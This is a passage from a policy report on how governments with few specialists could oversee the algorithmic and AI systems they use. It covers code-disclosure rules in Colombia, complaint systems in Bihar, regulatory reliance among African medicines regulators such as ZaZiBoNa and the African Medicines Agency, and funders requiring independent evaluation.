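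By then the emergency that the app was built for had passed, but in September 2025 Colombia's inspector general and ombudsman issued a joint directive under one of the court's orders that applies to public bodies generally. According to Cuatrecasas, a law firm, these bodies must now publish information about the algorithmic systems they use, and must answer a request for source code with either the code or an explanation of it. Contractors must comply too.

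The option to explain instead of disclose could become a loophole. The digital-rights group Karisma (2025) objected that a draft of the directive made copyright its first guiding principle, although officials had used copyright to justify withholding the CoronApp code. A good test of the directive would be to count the agencies that have published their systems and those that have refused to release code.

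Releasing code is also simpler than repairing millions of decisions. In January 2025, South Africa's High Court struck down several rules for the SRD grant, including the online-only application process and the ban on new evidence in appeals. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in August 2026 but had not ruled by late November, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. The Treasury has insisted that a policy to replace the grant wait for the judgment. Someone wrongly refused the grant in January 2025 has therefore waited almost two years since the High Court ruled in applicants' favour.

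### Who complains, and what their complaints can show

Critics often object that complaint systems mostly help people who are already well connected. Evidence from Bihar gives this some support. Ward members were at least five times as likely as other citizens to file a complaint, and complaints fell sharply with distance from the hearing office. If an agency fixed only the cases people complained about, the people who least needed good service could be the ones who got it.

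But the Scheduled Caste ward members in the trial were not well connected by the standards of local politics, and many of them complained once someone offered to help. Bihar's hearings also put them in a room with more powerful officials who had to answer them. This suggests that much of the inequality arises because complaining is difficult, and a government can make it easier.

Complaints can also help people who don't complain. If a third of the 5,000 complaints in the example had the same cause, such as a bad match with the vehicle register, the agency could search its files for other refusals with that cause. If the same share applied to the 45,000 people who never complained, it would find about 15,000 of them. Bihar's government planned in 2018 to study the root causes of its five most common complaints for a similar reason.

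Complaints are a poor guide to where errors are most common. Suppose a city and a remote district each have 1,000 wrongful refusals, but the city produces 300 complaints and the district 30. An agency that assigned investigators by number of complaints would send most of them to the city. Checking a random sample of refusals from each place, or phoning a random sample of the people refused, would show that the district had just as many errors but far fewer people able to complain. The agency could then put its next help desk in the district.

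## Sharing oversight with other countries and with funders

A government with only two or three people who can examine an AI model could save much of their time by using an examination done in another country. Medicines regulators have done this for years through regulatory reliance, in which one regulator bases its own decision on another's assessment.

### How medicines regulators share work

WHO "prequalifies" a medicine by reviewing the company's data, inspecting its factories and considering test results. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* sets out how the company can then register the medicine in a participating country. The company submits the dossier that WHO approved, declares any differences, and lets WHO share its confidential reports with named officials at the national regulator. The regulator can skip the full review and the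 factory inspection. It has 90 days to decide whether to register the medicine for sale and another 30 to announce the decision.

At a webinar hosted by IFPMA (2024), the drug industry's international federation, WHO staff reported that the procedure had led to 1,050 registrations by August 2024. The median registration took 77 working days, including the companies' time. Sixty-seven regulators had joined, but the staff listed low uptake and unresponsive regulators among the problems. Since 2020, the procedure had produced fewer than two registrations a year per regulator.

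A related procedure covers products that a trusted regulator, such as the European Medicines Agency, has already approved. *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2026) reports 243 registrations by October 2025, with a median registration time of 111 working days that year. Zambia approved lenacapavir, a long-acting drug that prevents HIV, in 12 working days, and Zimbabwe approved it in 18. These are among the fastest cases, so the median is a better guide to what a regulator can expect.

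Countries can also share the review itself. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia set up ZaZiBoNa in 2013 because all four had backlogs and too few assessors. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A company sends the same application, with a fee, to at least two countries. One country reviews the product, a second reviews it again, and WHO checks the quality of their reports. Assessors discuss the product at a quarterly meeting and make a recommendation, but each country decides for itself.

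The ZaZiBoNa scheme considered 289 products in its first six years. It recommended against 20% of those it finished reviewing, so it did not approve products automatically. The median time to a recommendation was nine months in most years, but 18 months in 2018. Some of the researchers who reported these figures worked for Zimbabwe's regulator, which coordinates the scheme, though they report its delays openly. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of only $2,768 per recommendation.

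National offices can lose much of the time that joint review saves. Countries had registered only 152 of the 235 products ZaZiBoNa had reviewed. In a similar East African scheme, the median time for joint review fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, but national registration then took another seven months, against a target of three. Some ZaZiBoNa members tracked applications by hand and sent questions to companies late or not at all. A weak office can rely on the joint scientific review, but its staff still have to open the file, answer letters and make a decision.

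These schemes also depend on which products companies choose to submit. Niyibizi and colleagues cite a study that found 28% of essential medicines unregistered in Kenya, 40% in Uganda and 50% in Tanzania. An AI scheme that relied on voluntary submissions would probably miss many of the systems that most need checking.

### The African Medicines Agency

African governments are trying to coordinate this work across the continent. They began a joint programme in 2009 and adopted a treaty for an African Medicines Agency in 2019. The agency started work in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2025. Nigeria has become the 34th of the African Union's 55 members to ratify the treaty (Obinna, *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*, October 2026).

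That month the agency also launched seven expert committees and a hub for training regulators, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agency will concentrate on vaccines and other complex products, for which many countries lack experts. It is too new to judge by its results, and it had published no detailed budget by July 2026. Its early support included a €10 million grant from the European Commission, according to EMA's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*.

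The agency's head, Delese Mimi Darko, does not want it to replace national regulators. In an interview for *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel* (Adepoju, 2026), Darko said that national regulators must check that the product entering the country is the one the agency approved, and must monitor its quality and safety afterwards. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medical products* likewise presents reliance as a way to free staff to check medicines already on sale. If patients in one district fall ill, someone in that country has to notice and trace the batch.

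### Why an AI system is harder to approve from abroad

Reliance works for medicines because a tablet sold in Lusaka should be identical to the one a reviewer assessed elsewhere. Roldão Santos writes that "product sameness is the underlying principle". Ensuring sameness takes effort even for medicines, and some companies sent different dossiers to different ZaZiBoNa members despite the rules.

Two governments can run the same software and get very different shares of false flags. Suppose a fraud detector flags 90% of ineligible claims and 5% of eligible ones. In a country where 10% of claims are ineligible, 1,000 claims would produce 90 correct flags and 45 false ones, so a third of the flags would be false. In a country where 1% are ineligible, 1,000 claims would produce 9 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so about 85% of the flags would be false.

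In practice, the software's 90% and 5% rates would also change, because its performance depends on how departments spell names, how old the records are and which languages people use. Phone data identified poor people much better in Togo than in Bangladesh. The procedure around the software matters too, because a false flag does less harm if an official visits the family before stopping its food.

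AI systems also change more often than medicines. WHO's procedure gives regulators 30 working days to decide on a change to a registered product, using the original reviewer's assessment of the change. An AI supplier may update a model several times a year. A country relying on a foreign review would at least need the supplier to state the exact version and settings, and report when either changes.

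Some of the work is still easy to share.

| Work | What countries can share | What each country still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Security tests | Results for the same version | Test its own settings and connections |
| Supplier's documents | One confidential file on design, training data and updates | Confirm that it is running the version described |
| Language tests | Questions and trusted answers in a common language | Add local dialects, programmes and rules |
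| Auditors | Trained people on loan from a neighbour | Give them files and legal access |
| Error rates | Sampling methods and software | Check a random sample of its own decisions |
| Redress | Complaint forms and training for hearing officers | Hear complaints, reverse decisions and repay people |

Suppose ten countries buy the same record-matching software, and a technical review takes specialists 100 days. Ten separate reviews would take 1,000 days. If one country reviewed the software and a second repeated the review, as in ZaZiBoNa, the group would need only 200. Each country would still need about 91 officer-days to check a sample of its own decisions. Sharing would therefore save 800 days of specialists' time, which is the hardest to find, but no caseworkers' time.

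Clinical software is probably the best place to start, because medicines and device regulators already know how to share reviews. WHO's procedure also covers diagnostic tests, and WHO (2026) reports 41 registrations of such tests in 2025. One of the African Medicines Agency's new committees deals with medical devices, diagnostics and emerging technologies. If that committee reviewed software that reads chest X-rays, a small country could rely on the committee's assessment of the supplier's evidence, then compare the software's readings with laboratory results for a few hundred local patients.

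### What regional and international bodies offer

No regional body yet does this for the AI that governments use. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, but individual systems, such as those used for benefits, still need to be inspected. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics the same year. The medicines agency took 16 years to get from a joint programme to a working office, so either organisation could usefully begin with something much smaller than a new agency, such as a shared list of the AI systems its members have bought and the tests they have run.

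AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the institutes' international network has eleven members, and they count only Kenya and Singapore as part of the Global South. They also point out that the institutes have no mandate to monitor systems already in use or to measure their effects on people.

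Kenya could still benefit from belonging to the network. If a ministry's chatbot runs on a model that another institute has tested for security flaws, Kenya doesn't need to repeat all of those tests. But Kenya can't use them to check whether its health insurance formula overcharges poor families, because that requires evidence from Kenyan households.

Most countries have no seat in such groups. Deasey-Weinstein's *When the framework doesn't fit* cites a United Nations count of 118 countries that take part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Deasey-Weinstein leads AI work for a government taskforce in the Cayman Islands, which have 89,000 people and no AI regulator. The plan there is to have existing bodies, including the financial regulator and the ombudsman, oversee AI, and to get advice from officials in places such as Singapore, Malta and the Isle of Man. The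 Cayman Islands are rich, so the plan addresses the problem of being small rather than poor, but a poorer government could also afford to consult officials abroad.

Regulatory sandboxes, another popular idea, let companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision, usually for a limited time and with some rules relaxed. A sandbox can teach officials about a technology, but each trial takes staff time, and the sandbox covers only the companies that apply. A ministry doesn't need relaxed rules to test its own software before launch, and it could invite officials from neighbouring countries to watch.

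### Funders as overseers

Unlike regional bodies and safety institutes, a funder can often make a ministry open its files, because it can make access a condition of funding. A funder's backing helped the auditors of the Latin American child-welfare model get its data.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to routinely require independent evaluation of the AI they fund, from design through to daily use. Funders would pay for the evaluation from the project's budget and give the most scrutiny to systems with the most power over people. Evaluators would measure what happened to the people affected, with help from local communities. Funders would also add AI to their usual vetting and impact studies, require in the contract, before anyone knew the results, that they be published, and pay for tests that work on any supplier's model.

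No major funder is known to make independent evaluation a binding condition. The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, its main set of safeguards for the projects it finances, did not mention AI as of a 2026 review, though the Bank could still require independent evaluation in an individual loan. The Inter-American Development Bank has gone a little further. In 2020 it had Eticas screen for ethical problems in AI projects seeking pandemic funding, and it later kept the screening as a standing internal tool. Like GIZ's assessments, though, screening comes too early to measure a system's errors in use.

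Funding conditions have worked in other fields. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that more than 80% of researchers complied with rules on free public access once funders made grant payments depend on compliance. They also credit the Equator Principles, under which banks have required environmental and social assessments since 2003, with creating new professions in poorer regions. Eticas would gain business from a similar rule for AI, but the precedents are still encouraging.

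Funders have less influence than the proposal implies. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that a small number of institutions fund most of the important AI in poorer countries, directly or through governments. But they estimate dedicated funding for AI in development at $350–600 million a year, while Brazil's national AI plan averages about $850 million a year. The estimate understates funders' influence, because general loans can also pay for automated systems, as World Bank loans did for Jordan's cash transfers. Still, funders have little influence over a system that Brazil or an Indian state pays for itself. Their conditions would matter most in poor countries that depend heavily on aid.

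Those are also the countries where donors have most often rewarded reforms that existed only on paper. If a funder asks only for an evaluation report, the ministry can supply one without fixing anything, and it may hire whoever will write the most favorable one. The funder could instead choose and pay the evaluator itself, as in Gujarat's reformed pollution audits. It should also hold back part of the money until the ministry has fixed the faults that need little time or staff.

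Citizens may also have little say in what a funder does with the findings. Funders want their projects to look successful, and a funder's involvement did not get the child-welfare audit published. Requiring publication in the contract would help, if the report goes to the country's parliament and audit office in a language people there can read. A ministry that answers only to a donor may stop measuring errors when the grant ends. Niyibizi and colleagues list dependence on donors as a recurring problem in medicines regulation too, although ZaZiBoNa reduces it by having the host country pay for each meeting.

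The sovereignty objection is strongest when a funder tells a government which system to buy or how to set its benefit rules. Requiring the government to measure and publish the system's error rate is much less intrusive, and the government would still decide what to do about the result. But a poor country can't easily refuse a condition attached to money it needs, so it matters who sets the terms. In 2025, African governments announced a $60 billion AI fund for the continent. If they raise the money, they could attach evaluation requirements of their own.

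In the meantime, a funder could pay the national audit office to run the evaluations, and foreign specialists could help with the first one or two. The office would keep the test cases, the sampling method and the trained staff after the specialists left, and could use them to evaluate systems that no funder had paid for.
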